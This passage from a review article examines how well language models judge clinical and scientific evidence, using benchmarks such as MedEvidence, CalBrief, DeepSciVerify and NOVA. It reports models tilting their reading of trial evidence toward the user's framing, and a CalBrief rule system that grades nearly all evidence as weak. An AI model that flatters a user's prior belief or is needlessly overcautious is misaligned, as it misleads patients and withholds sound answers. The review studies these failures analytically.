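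A model's reading of the evidence also depends on how the user phrases the question. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed sets of trial abstracts and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" A model judge then sorted the answers by whether they described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain. Two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when both responded to the same positive question, and 72.0% of the time when one responded to a positive question and the other to a negative one.

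The four-point effect is small compared with the 24% of pairs that disagreed when the wording was identical. The effect was larger when the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%. A patient who already believes in a treatment may therefore get a more favourable account of the same abstracts than one who doubts it.

### Weak evidence from several studies

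Evidence can be weak even when nobody has oversold it. A trial may be small or have missing data, and trials of the same treatment may disagree. Reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research, use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of their findings as high, moderate, low or very low. Researchers can compare a model's judgement with these ratings.

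*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind the reviewers' answer and five options: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, and insufficient data. The models had the full text of 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstracts of the others, so the results combine full-text and abstract-only reading.

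DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong.

The researchers conclude that the models were overconfident, but they never asked the models for a confidence figure. Instead, they counted how often the models chose "uncertain effect" on questions where the reviewers had found the effect too uncertain to call. Every model did poorly on these questions, and the most common mistake was to answer "no difference".

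For example, one question concerned a trial in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for contacts of a case. The reviewers considered its result on infections inconclusive because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the difference was not significant, the same mistake the breast-cancer investigators made when they called their treatment at least as effective. The model also relied on symptomatic infections, though the question was about all infections. No model answered correctly, even though the full text was available.

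Not all the errors are in that direction. In another question that every model got wrong, the reviewers had pooled two surgical studies and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 cited an apparent conflict between the studies and answered "uncertain effect".

The answer key also limits what MedEvidence can show about certainty. If the reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer was "lower". A model that gave this answer would be marked correct whether it stated the finding as a fact or was more cautious than the reviewers.

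### Were the models unsceptical?

The same researchers also conclude that models lack scientific scepticism, though their evidence for this is weaker. Models agreed with the reviewers less often when the certainty of the evidence was lower, which could mean that they trusted poor studies too much. But where the evidence was poor, the right answer was mostly "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and the models had particular trouble with "uncertain effect". The fall in accuracy may therefore be the same finding as before.

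They also compared questions by how many of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. To measure agreement, they gave DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when all the studies agreed and 41.21% when none did. This gap may not show that the model follows its sources and can't overrule them, because its own answers determined which studies counted as agreeing.

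The 92.45% therefore covers questions that DeepSeek V3 had already got right from every study separately, so a high score was to be expected, especially where a question had only one study and the two tests were almost identical. The 41.21% is rather encouraging, because it includes questions that the model got wrong from each study alone but right from several together.

The paper also has no human score to compare with the models' scores. It contrasts the models with human experts, but it uses the experts' conclusions as the answer key, so the experts are right by definition. A second team of reviewers with the same documents might not have matched the first team on every question either.

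A more detailed prompt did little to help. It told the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise the design and population of each study, and grade its evidence before answering. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%, and models still did worse where the evidence was less certain.

### Newer comparisons with Cochrane reviews

More recent tests have agents find the evidence themselves. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, used more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews. They split each answer into single facts, then counted how many the review supported and how many of the review's facts the answer included. The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 on a measure that combines the two, where 1 is perfect. An answer can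 score badly by omitting facts or by adding true ones that aren't in the review, so the result shows that the task is hard, but not that the answers were overconfident.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested whether the wording of agents' answers matched Cochrane reviewers' certainty in the evidence. Four agents running on open-weight models (which anyone can download) searched two medical databases, read abstracts, and answered 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. To match, an answer had to use a plain statement for high-certainty evidence, "probably" or "likely" for moderate, "may" or "might" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low.

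The agents failed this requirement more often than any other, in 19% to 33% of their answers. In 78% of those failures, the wording was too strong. The scale doesn't explain this imbalance, because about as many questions left room to be too cautious (55) as too confident (52). The agents were also allowed to look up the Cochrane review, whose abstract often states how certain the evidence is, so any agent that found it could have copied the reviewers' judgement instead of making its own.

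Some of the failures were slight, such as "probably" where the reviewers' grade called for "may". Gumus also wrote the scoring criteria alone, and physicians have not finished reviewing them. The judge was a model, though a second judge from another model family gave the same result for wording. The finding fits the fourth premise better than anything in MedEvidence, because Gumus compared how certain an answer sounded with how certain the evidence was.

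When Gumus hid the reviews and restricted the agents to studies that the reviewers could have found, average scores fell from 0.839–0.895 to 0.320–0.570. The scores cover effect size, harms and citations as well as certainty, so they don't show how much of the fall came from misjudged certainty.

### Asking a model to grade the evidence

If models state weak findings too firmly in ordinary answers, a developer could ask them to grade the evidence as a separate step, but this can only work if the model has some evidence to grade. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gave 22 open-weight models single clinical claims, without an abstract, and asked them to rate the support for each as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model was right 22.2% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

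Tayebi Arasteh then trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the models' internal activity, and it was right about 47% of the time. Always answering "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. Tayebi Arasteh interprets the classifier's result as a signal of evidence strength that models contain but don't express. However, the signal came largely from the words in the claim and didn't carry over to other topics or grading systems.

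The models' poor results are also less serious than they seem. Most of the claims came from single trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's automatically estimated risk of bias ranked against the others, which a doctor who saw only the claim couldn't have known either. The experiment is a good reason not to ask a model how strong the evidence is for a claim shown on its own, but it doesn't show how the model would judge the evidence if it had the abstract.

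### A grading policy that was too cautious

*CalBrief* (2026) tested grading with the papers supplied, and the main error was in the opposite direction. Its developers collected 16 sets of papers on AI topics such as web agents and language-model safety, and wrote 96 takeaways from them. After checking by hand, they labelled the evidence for 61 takeaways as moderate and for 35 as weak. A narrow takeaway, such as one about performance on a single benchmark, counted as moderate if the papers directly supported it, even if nobody had tested the method anywhere else.

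In their system, a language model extracted the relevant points from the papers and a fixed set of rules chose the label. The rules gave "insufficient evidence" if no paper supported the takeaway, and "uncertain" if, for example, the papers lacked outside validation that seemed relevant to the claim. A takeaway could be "moderate" only if at least two different kinds of paper supported it and there was no serious gap. The rules labeled all other takeaways "weak".

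The system chose the right label for 3 of the 96 takeaways. Calling every takeaway moderate would have got 61 right, and three language models that graded the takeaways without the rules got between 61 and 66. The rules left only two of the 61 moderate takeaways as moderate. They penalized a takeaway for lacking broader evidence even when it made no broader claim.

To find out why the system did so badly, the developers added its features one at a time and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash grade the same takeaways each time. They scored the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "moderate" and "weak". A label's F1 score combines the share of takeaways given the label that deserved it with the share of takeaways deserving the label that were given it.

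| Set-up | Average macro-F1 | Drop from the row above | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels (moderate, weak) | 0.530 | – | – |
| Four labels | 0.223 | 0.307 | 63% |
| Four labels, with notes on gaps and scope | 0.219 | 0.005 | 1% |
| The full system with its rules | 0.041 | 0.178 | 36% |

Most of the drop came from adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the available labels. Telling the models about gaps in the evidence made almost no further difference, and the fixed rules accounted for the rest.

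The 63% shows that the models often chose the new labels, "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence", but it doesn't measure excessive caution. The answer key had only two other labels, so the new ones always counted as errors. A model that used them for the weakest evidence lost as many marks as one that used them at random.

The developers therefore tried converting the four labels back to two after the models had answered, counting "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as "weak". In the best case, Claude Sonnet's score rose from 0.270 to 0.647, above the 0.555 it had achieved when it could choose only between "moderate" and "weak", so its extra labels had evidently carried some useful information. But the best converted scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 0.608 and 0.513, slightly below the 0.622 and 0.550 they had achieved with two labels.

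Even after the labels are converted, the fixed rules get only 37 of the 96 takeaways right. They get all 35 weak ones but only 2 of the 61 moderate ones. The rules therefore really are too cautious, whereas the models' apparent overcaution may be mostly a product of the scoring.

The models in this test readily chose "uncertain", while those in MedEvidence avoided it. The models and subjects differed, but the difference in questions may matter more. MedEvidence asked what a treatment does, which a model can answer without considering how good the studies are, whereas *CalBrief* asked how strong the evidence was. Similarly, in the experiments on spin, models were less swayed by spin when the prompt made them look for it first.

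*CalBrief* is a small pilot. Two people independently graded the strength of only 12 takeaways, and they agreed on all of them. Someone would need to grade the takeaways again with all four labels to find out whether the models were too cautious or the answer key was too coarse.

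## What changes when the model reads the full text

The body of a paper contains much of what a reader needs to judge how far to trust the abstract, such as outcomes the abstract omits, the sample size and the limitations. Full text lets models answer questions that abstracts leave open. It could also reduce their overconfidence, but there is little evidence on whether it makes their answers more cautious where they should be.

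### Questions an abstract can't answer

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced LitQA2, a test of 248 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote each question so that the answer is in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. They asked about obscure intermediate findings from very recent papers and dropped any question that an existing AI system or a person could answer from another source. Every question includes the option of saying there is insufficient information to answer.

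In 2024, the researchers' own system, PaperQA2, got 66.0% of the questions right. People who had a PhD or were working towards one got 67.7%. They had about a week to answer, could use their universities' subscriptions, and were paid according to how well they did. PaperQA2 chose "insufficient information" for 21.9% of the questions, more often than the people did, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 12% of the questions, compared with roughly 24% for the people.

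Current systems do better on a harder version. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) removed the answer options, so the model had to come up with the answer itself. GPT-5.4 got 70.3% right with web search and 78.9% with Librarian, a tool that searches the Europe PMC database and returns relevant sentences from the papers it finds. Librarian always processes a paper's abstract, and adds up to 15 paragraphs from the body if the full text is openly available.

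Without any retrieval, GPT-5.4 attempted every question but got only 17.6% right. That looks like overconfidence, although the score doesn't measure how firmly the model worded its answers.

*Scientific Agentic Intelligence via a Science-Aware Loop* (2026) reports that a group of open models with full text scored roughly 82% to 95% on LitQA2. These scores may not measure the same thing as GPT-5.4's, so they don't show that the open models are ahead. But they suggest that finding a specific fact in the body of a paper is no longer a major obstacle.

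LitQA2 questions have short, definite answers, however. A model can do well on them without ever judging how strong the evidence is.

### How often the detail is missing

LitQA2 tests facts chosen because abstracts omit them, so it doesn't show how often abstracts omit the claims people actually look up. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough figure for one area of biology. It uses dictyBase, a database about the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*, in which expert curators write short statements about genes and cite a paper for each.

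A Llama 3.3 model compared the statements with the abstracts of the cited papers, for a total of 1,857 pairs. It classified the abstract as supporting the full statement in 44% of pairs, supporting only its core in 35%, and insufficient in the remaining 21%. For example, one statement is that the messenger RNA of the gene *pkaC* peaks at 20 hours of development, but the abstract of the cited paper describes the study only in broad terms.

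If these labels are right, more than half of the statements contain something a model with only the abstract couldn't confirm. No expert checked the labels, and some citations may not support their statements. Curators also record unusually specific facts, so the share would probably be lower for questions from patients or journalists.

### Searching full text and reading it

Missing detail also makes papers harder to find. Wang and colleagues gave a search system the curator's statement and had it look for the cited paper, first in a collection of abstracts and then in one that also contained the body text of papers, split into chunks. Among statements for which the abstract was insufficient, adding the body text improved the result for 46.6% and worsened it for 8.0%.

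One of those statements was that amoebae lacking the gene *gefE* are less sensitive to a signalling chemical called DIF. The cited paper ranked 54th in the search of abstracts because its abstract doesn't mention DIF sensitivity. It ranked first once the system could search the body text.

Wang and colleagues scored each search by the reciprocal of the paper's rank, so first place earned 1, second place 0.5 and anything below tenth place 0. Where the abstract was insufficient, searching the full text raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.39. Where the abstract contained the full detail, searching abstracts alone averaged 0.80. Searching the full text therefore recovered only part of what the abstracts had left out. The study did not test whether a model could answer a question from a paper once the search had found it.

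*ScholarCatalyst* tested an agent that searched only titles and abstracts but could then read more of the papers it found. The researchers compared six reading policies, which let the agent see the introduction, the methods, the bibliography, both the introduction and the bibliography, the full paper, or any section it asked for. None of them changed the share of relevant papers in the agent's top 20 by more than four percentage points.

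The experiment's setup limited how much reading full papers could help. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and had five rounds to divide between searching and reading, so each paper it opened left less room for searching. The tool also cut off each reading at 12,000 characters, about 41% of a typical paper's body. And the task was to find papers that might inspire a project, which depends little on the details of a result. Together, the two studies suggest that body text helps most when the search itself covers it, because an agent won't get to read a paper that its search missed because of the abstract.

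### Recognising when the abstract isn't enough

Once a model has the right abstract, it still has to detect when the abstract doesn't settle the question. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SciTance, a dataset of sentences in which one paper cites another. Each sentence comes with an abstract, and its claim is labeled as supported, contradicted, or undecidable for lack of information. GPT-3.5 produced the contradicted claims by negating real sentences.

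Four models judged 565 of these claims from the abstracts alone, and they made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 labelled claims undecidable too often. It identified 81% of the undecidable claims but also labelled 33% of the supported claims undecidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only 56% of the undecidable claims and labelled 34% of them supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash made both mistakes. It identified only 61% of the undecidable claims and labelled 29% of the supported claims undecidable. GPT-4, the oldest model, was the most balanced. It identified 74% of the undecidable claims, 81% of the supported claims and 86% of the contradicted claims.

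Whether a model fails to notice what an abstract leaves out, as the fourth premise of the argument for overconfidence says, therefore depends on the model. The premise fits Claude Sonnet 4.6 fairly well and GPT-5.4 badly. (Sadeghi and colleagues call these patterns "calibration", but they collected verdicts and not confidence figures, so they couldn't compare confidence with accuracy.)

The models had much less trouble telling support from contradiction. On a separate set of test claims, all of which the abstract either supported or contradicted, they were right between 86.5% and 93.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this set, but it was also the worst at identifying claims that the abstract couldn't settle.

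### A rule for when to open the paper

Sadeghi and colleagues built a system, DeepSciVerify, that makes use of these differences. It checks a claim against a cited paper in two stages:

1. The system finds the paper's abstract, using identifiers in the citation if there are any and a title search if not.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the claim and the abstract. If it answers "supports" or "contradicts", that is the final verdict and the system stops.
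3. If GPT-5.4 answers "not enough information", the system looks for a free copy of the full text.
4. It splits the paper into chunks, converts the chunks and the claim into embeddings, and picks up to two chunks that are most similar to the claim.
5. GPT-4 reads the claim, the chunks and the abstract, with an instruction to treat the chunks as the main evidence, and gives the final verdict. This can still be "not enough information".

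Under this rule, the two kinds of first-stage mistake have very different consequences. If GPT-5.4 is too cautious, the system only wastes some time, because GPT-4 checks again. If GPT-5.4 wrongly outputs "supports", nothing later can correct it. A cautious model is therefore the right choice for the first stage, even though its caution lowers its score when it is used alone.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts on the 91 test claims. The last column gives the number of correct answers, calculated from these percentages.

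| System | Abstract only | With full text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 81.3% | 74, then 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 79.1% | 67, then 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 75.8% | 67, then 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 82.4% | 73, then 75 |
| DeepSciVerify (GPT-5.4, then GPT-4) | – | 86.7% | 78 or 79 |

GPT-4 probably got the same number right with the full text as with the abstract alone, even though its score fell from 82.2% to 81.3%. The abstract-only percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 90, and the single models' full-text percentages to whole numbers out of 91. GPT-4's two scores match 74 out of 90 and 74 out of 91.

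### What the 86.7% shows

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that full text works best when a system uses it selectively. They contrast DeepSciVerify with "naive" use of full text, which improved the other scores only a little.

The experiment as described doesn't quite fit this conclusion. The single models in the full-text column also fetched passages only when they had found the abstract insufficient, so no system in the comparison read the full text for every claim. DeepSciVerify differs from them in using a different model for each of the two stages. GPT-5.4 got 72 claims right when it handled both stages and GPT-4 got 74, but the pair got 78 or 79. A cautious first model and a more decisive second one may complement each other.

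How the system chooses its passages may also matter. When a language model rather than the embedding search picked the passages, the system answered about three fewer questions correctly, scoring 83.3%.

All of these differences are small for a test of 91 claims. The margin of error on a score of 86.7% is about seven points in either direction, and DeepSciVerify's lead over GPT-4 with abstracts alone is only four or five claims. Sadeghi and colleagues also advise caution because the test set is small.

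DeepSciVerify settled 61 of the 91 claims from the abstract and got 57 of them right. It opened the paper for the other 30. Of these, it reached a correct verdict on 13 that GPT-5.4 had missed, rightly left 9 undecided, wrongly left one undecided, and gave a wrong verdict on 7.

Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the 7 wrong verdicts to noise in the passages, but the labels could also be the cause. SciTance pairs each claim with an abstract, so its labels seem to be based on the abstract and not the whole paper. If an abstract doesn't address a claim but the results section confirms it, the label would be "not enough information", and a system that read the results and answered "supports" would be marked wrong even though it was right about the paper. Checking the 7 claims against the full papers would show whether this happened.

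The same feature of the labels affects the 13 successes. If a claim is labeled "supports", the abstract should already have been enough. In those cases the second stage mostly corrected GPT-5.4's excessive caution, and it's unclear how often it found evidence that the abstract lacked.

The rule also does little to guard against abstracts that oversell their results, because the system reads the full paper only when the abstract leaves the claim undecided. If the abstract of a failed trial presents the treatment as a success, GPT-5.4 may well answer "supports" and the system will stop there. To catch spin, the system would have to read some papers in full because their abstracts were confidently worded.

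An experiment in *EMBL AI Librarian* provides some further evidence that a few well-chosen passages can replace a whole paper. It used ProClaim, a system that checks claims about how proteins interact against the literature. ProClaim normally reads retrieved papers in full and extracts the relevant facts. When it instead used sentences selected by Librarian, its agreement with expert verdicts on 419 claims rose from 75% to 80%. This version of ProClaim also used a different search engine and simplified one of the later steps, so the selection of sentences may not account for all of the improvement.

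### More findings at a higher price

*Affinage* compared abstracts with full papers on a summarising task. In its tool, one model extracts findings about a gene from the literature, and a second uses only those findings to describe what the gene does. The first model extracted 1,075 findings for 76 genes from full papers, 16.2% more than the 925 it extracted from the abstracts, but used about fifteen times as many tokens.

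The extra findings didn't make the final accounts noticeably better. A judge model from another model family rated the full-text version better for 20 genes, the abstract version better for 24, and the two as tied for 33. The developers conclude that abstracts are the right default for their purpose, which is to describe nearly every human gene in general terms.

Their conclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but it may understate what full text can add. The developers had obtained fewer than half of the cited papers, so the "full-text" version still relied on abstracts for many of them. A short account of a gene also has little room for the extra detail that full text provides.

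The comparison doesn't measure overconfidence, because the developers instruct the second model to write without hedges. The tool records open questions separately, next to the individual findings. Both versions of an account would therefore sound equally sure, regardless of any limitations described in the papers.

The developers also argue that reading only abstracts makes the tool miss findings but doesn't let false ones through unnoticed, because they check its accounts against the source text and a claim that went beyond that text would fail. In that check, a model judge found support for 97.95% of 97,111 claims. But the source text is the abstracts, so if an abstract overstates a finding and the tool repeats it, the claim passes.

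Full text also takes longer to fetch. Sadeghi and colleagues needed an average of 4.2 seconds to find an abstract and 12.5 seconds to find a full paper, and one paper in twenty took nearly a minute or longer. They obtained the full text of 81% of the 412 papers cited in SciTance, far more than the developers of Affinage did. About three quarters of those copies came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, so the rate would probably be lower in fields without such an archive.

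### When part of a paper is worse than none

A system that retrieves passages shows the model only fragments of a paper, and the choice of fragments matters. In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) asked five models whether scientific claims were feasible, meaning consistent with established knowledge and testable by experiment. The models saw each claim alone or with a list of the source paper's experiments, a list of their outcomes, or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the main dataset.

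| Model | Claim only | Half the experiments | All experiments | All outcomes | Experiments and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 67 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 52 | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 48 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 53 | 57 | 66 | 65 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65 | 55 | 57 | 66 | 66 |

Every model except GPT-5.1 did worse with a description of the experiments that left out their outcomes than with no evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 67% to 48% when it was given half of the experiments.

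On a second dataset, which contains only feasible claims, the same four models did better when they saw the experiments. GPT-4o went from 79% to 98%, while GPT-5.1 again hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that a description of an experiment makes these models more likely to call a claim feasible, whatever the experiment found. That raises the score when every claim is feasible and lowers it when many aren't. If so, a retrieval system that returns a passage from the methods section without the matching result could make a model more likely to accept claims uncritically.

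Mohammadi and colleagues say that models given partial evidence overcommit instead of returning to uncertainty. But the models could not express uncertainty, because "feasible" and "infeasible" were the only permitted answers. With a third option, some might have declined to choose.

The last two columns matter most for comparing abstracts with full papers. An abstract usually gives results with little about methods, so it is closest to the condition with outcomes only. Adding the experiments to the outcomes changed no model's score on this task by more than a point. An expert would use information about the experiments to decide how far to trust the results, but a choice between two labels may be too crude to show whether the models did the same.

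### What the model already remembers

Any comparison between abstracts and full text may understate how much the full text adds, because the model may have been trained on the paper. If it retained material from the body, its answers draw on that material even when the prompt contains only the abstract.

Windisch (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 79% to 88% of the time when given only the title. Always answering "yes" would have been right 58.4% of the time.

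Few titles give away the result. When Windisch later rewrote the trials to reverse their outcomes, only 13 of the 250 titles needed a change. If the models had read the answer from those 13 titles and said "yes" to all the others, they would have scored about 61%. Their accuracy above that must come from subtler hints in the titles, such as the type of treatment, or from memory of the trials, and the experiment can't separate the two.

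Windisch also tested the models with only the paper's DOI, the string of characters that identifies it online. They were right 63% to 67% of the time, only slightly better than always saying "yes", and for Gemini and Claude the difference could be due to chance. A DOI can also reveal the journal, and some journals publish more successful trials than others.

In the reversed trials, where memory and text disagreed, the models' answers matched the altered abstract 96% to 99% of the time. The range was 95% to 99% when Windisch added the original DOI as a reminder of the real trial. So memory rarely overrides an abstract that states the result outright. It can influence the answer more when the abstract omits the result, which is the situation that experiments on missing information are designed to create.

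How much memory matters will depend on the papers. These trials came from seven leading journals, and other texts discuss such trials at length. Thelwall tested ordinary articles and found that models retained very little about them. On LitQA2, GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% without retrieval, which roughly indicates how much a current model can answer from memory or by a good guess. It scored 78.9% with retrieval, so memory can't explain most of that score.

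Researchers can deal with the problem in two ways. They can include a condition in which the model sees only the claim or question, and compare the other conditions with it. They can also use papers that appeared after the model's training ended. Mohammadi and colleagues did both, the second only where they knew the date, but they point out that a paper may have circulated earlier as a preprint or in someone else's summary.

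### Whether the answers sound less certain

None of these studies compares how certain a model's answers sound when it has only the abstract and when it has the full text. They count correct answers, extracted findings or papers found. A model could score higher on all of these measures and still state weak findings as facts.

The second stage of DeepSciVerify comes closest to testing this. GPT-5.4 had left all 30 claims undecided after reading the abstracts. Given passages from the papers, GPT-4 reached verdicts on 20 of them, and 13 of those were right. Full text made the system more decisive, which was usually an improvement. But the system used full text only when the abstract had left a claim undecided, so the experiment can't show whether reading a paper would make a model less confident in a claim that the abstract overstates.

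Reading the full text may not make a model more cautious. When Peters and Chin-Yee tested models on full articles, the models still stated the conclusions more broadly than the articles did. The body of a paper can also make a model more certain, since it contains supporting analyses as well as caveats, and often a conclusion as bold as the abstract.

Comparing a model's answers from the abstract with its answers from the full paper would require safeguards. Running the model a third time with no text, and including papers newer than its training data, would help rule out answers from memory. The judges shouldn't know which text the model had seen. The test set would need some papers whose bodies weaken the abstract's claim and some whose bodies strengthen it. Otherwise, a model that just hedged more when given longer input would appear to have understood the evidence.

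## Confidence scores when a model answers from retrieved text

Readers disagree about how confident a sentence sounds, but a developer can ask the model to give its confidence as a number. If the model can detect that an abstract doesn't settle a question, that number should be lower. Several experiments have collected confidence scores from models answering from retrieved text, though few used research papers.

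*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence: the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, the figure it states (verbalised confidence), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. Users normally see only the text, so they can't check the token probabilities.

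### Four small models and Wikipedia

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 2,550 general-knowledge questions from four public datasets. The models answered each question from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and stated a confidence from 0 to 100%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. It was lowest on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no answers (0.17 to 0.27), and highest on Bamboogle, which requires combining several facts (0.57 to 0.76).

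Most of the error was overconfidence. Models often gave confidence scores close to 100% on questions they mostly got wrong. The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher score about 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The same models were even less well calibrated without retrieval, so retrieval does not seem to be the cause of their overconfidence. With the same plain prompt, their average ECE was 0.54 to 0.68 without passages and 0.42 to 0.55 with them. This may be partly because retrieval makes more answers right, which would reduce the calibration error of a model that gives 90% confidence whatever it reads. Liu and colleagues suggest that related text also helps a model recognise what it doesn't know. Confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better with retrieval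 in seven of eight comparisons, which may support their suggestion.

### Adding unhelpful passages to a good one

To find out which passages worsen calibration, Liu and colleagues first gave two of the models only a passage containing the correct answer. They then added two passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of the same kind: contradictory (supporting a wrong answer), related to the question but not answering it, or irrelevant. The table gives the average ECE over the four question sets. The ranges show how it varied with the position of the correct passage.

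| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Correct, plus two related | 0.14–0.15 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Correct, plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correct, plus two contradictory | 0.45–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Related passages only | 0.26 | – |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.27 | – |

Contradictory passages did by far the most harm. On the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues plotted average confidence, adding contradictory passages made the models wrong much more often but barely changed their confidence. Related and irrelevant passages did less harm, but they raised the models' confidence even though they gave no information about the answer.

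The row with only related passages is the closest match to an abstract that omits the relevant detail. Llama's ECE was 0.26 in that row, nearly three times its ECE with the correct passage. ECE doesn't show whether the model lowered its confidence when the answer was missing, but there is a hint that it did. Llama's ECE was 0.54 with no passages, mostly from overconfidence, and 0.27 with only irrelevant ones. Irrelevant text is unlikely to have made its answers much more accurate, so the model was probably less confident than it was with no passages, although the prompts may have differed between the two tests. If so, it still didn't lower its confidence enough.

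These figures are also well below Llama's scores of 0.4 or more with real search results. Real passages may cause problems that the artificial ones don't, for example by seeming to answer a question they don't actually answer.

### An earlier medical study

In late 2024, by contrast, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues concluded in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that unrelated documents rarely raised a model's confidence. They gave nine open models multiple-choice medical questions and measured the probability each assigned to its chosen answer. When a document explaining the answer came before the question, adding two unrelated documents beside it changed average confidence in correct answers on the MedMCQA question set by at most 0.03.

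The exceptions include models that Ozaki and colleagues singled out for handling documents well. With three unrelated documents and no helpful one, Phi-3.5 still got about 52% of the MedMCQA questions right, the same as with no documents, but the average probability it assigned to its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to 0.80. The largest Qwen2.5 model assigned only slightly higher probabilities to its wrong answers, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 46%, so its calibration also got much worse.

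Token probabilities and stated confidence figures can behave differently, which may explain some of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Together, the two studies show that irrelevant text can make a model more confident, and how often this happens depends on the model and how you measure confidence.

### Training models to state better figures

Liu and colleagues then tried to train the problem away. They treat the model as a function $f(q, P)$ that takes a question $q$ and a set of passages $P$ and returns an answer with a confidence. They want it to follow three rules:

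1. If some passages contradict the correct answer, the model should respond as it would with no passages: $f(q, P) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, removing them should make no difference: $f(q, P) \approx f(q, P \setminus P_{\text{irr}})$.
3. If no passage helps, the model should again answer from memory: $f(q, P) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$.

To create training data, each model wrote 16 responses to each of several thousand questions, judging the passages before it answered. A program discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the rules. For each question, it kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. The researchers then balanced the different kinds of passage sets, which left 1,945 examples, and fine-tuned each model on its own examples.

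On the artificial passage sets, average ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296. The paper calls this a 10.9% improvement, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 27%. Average ECE fell more with real search results but still ended at 0.30 to 0.32. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory, so by that standard the trained models improved but were still poorly calibrated.

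About half the improvement on the artificial sets needed no training. Average ECE fell to 0.35 when the researchers only put the rules in the prompt, which is also an option for people who can't fine-tune their model.

Another training method got much further on questions without retrieved text. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model according to its stated confidence $p$, giving $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

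$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. The model therefore earns most by stating its actual chance of being right.

After training, expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's confidence also distinguished better answers from worse ones. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.166, where lower is better. Giving every answer 36% confidence would score about 0.23. Guo and colleagues use the model's confidence score to decide when a system should fetch documents, but it remains to be seen whether the score stays this accurate once the documents are in the prompt.

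### Should memory settle a conflict between sources?

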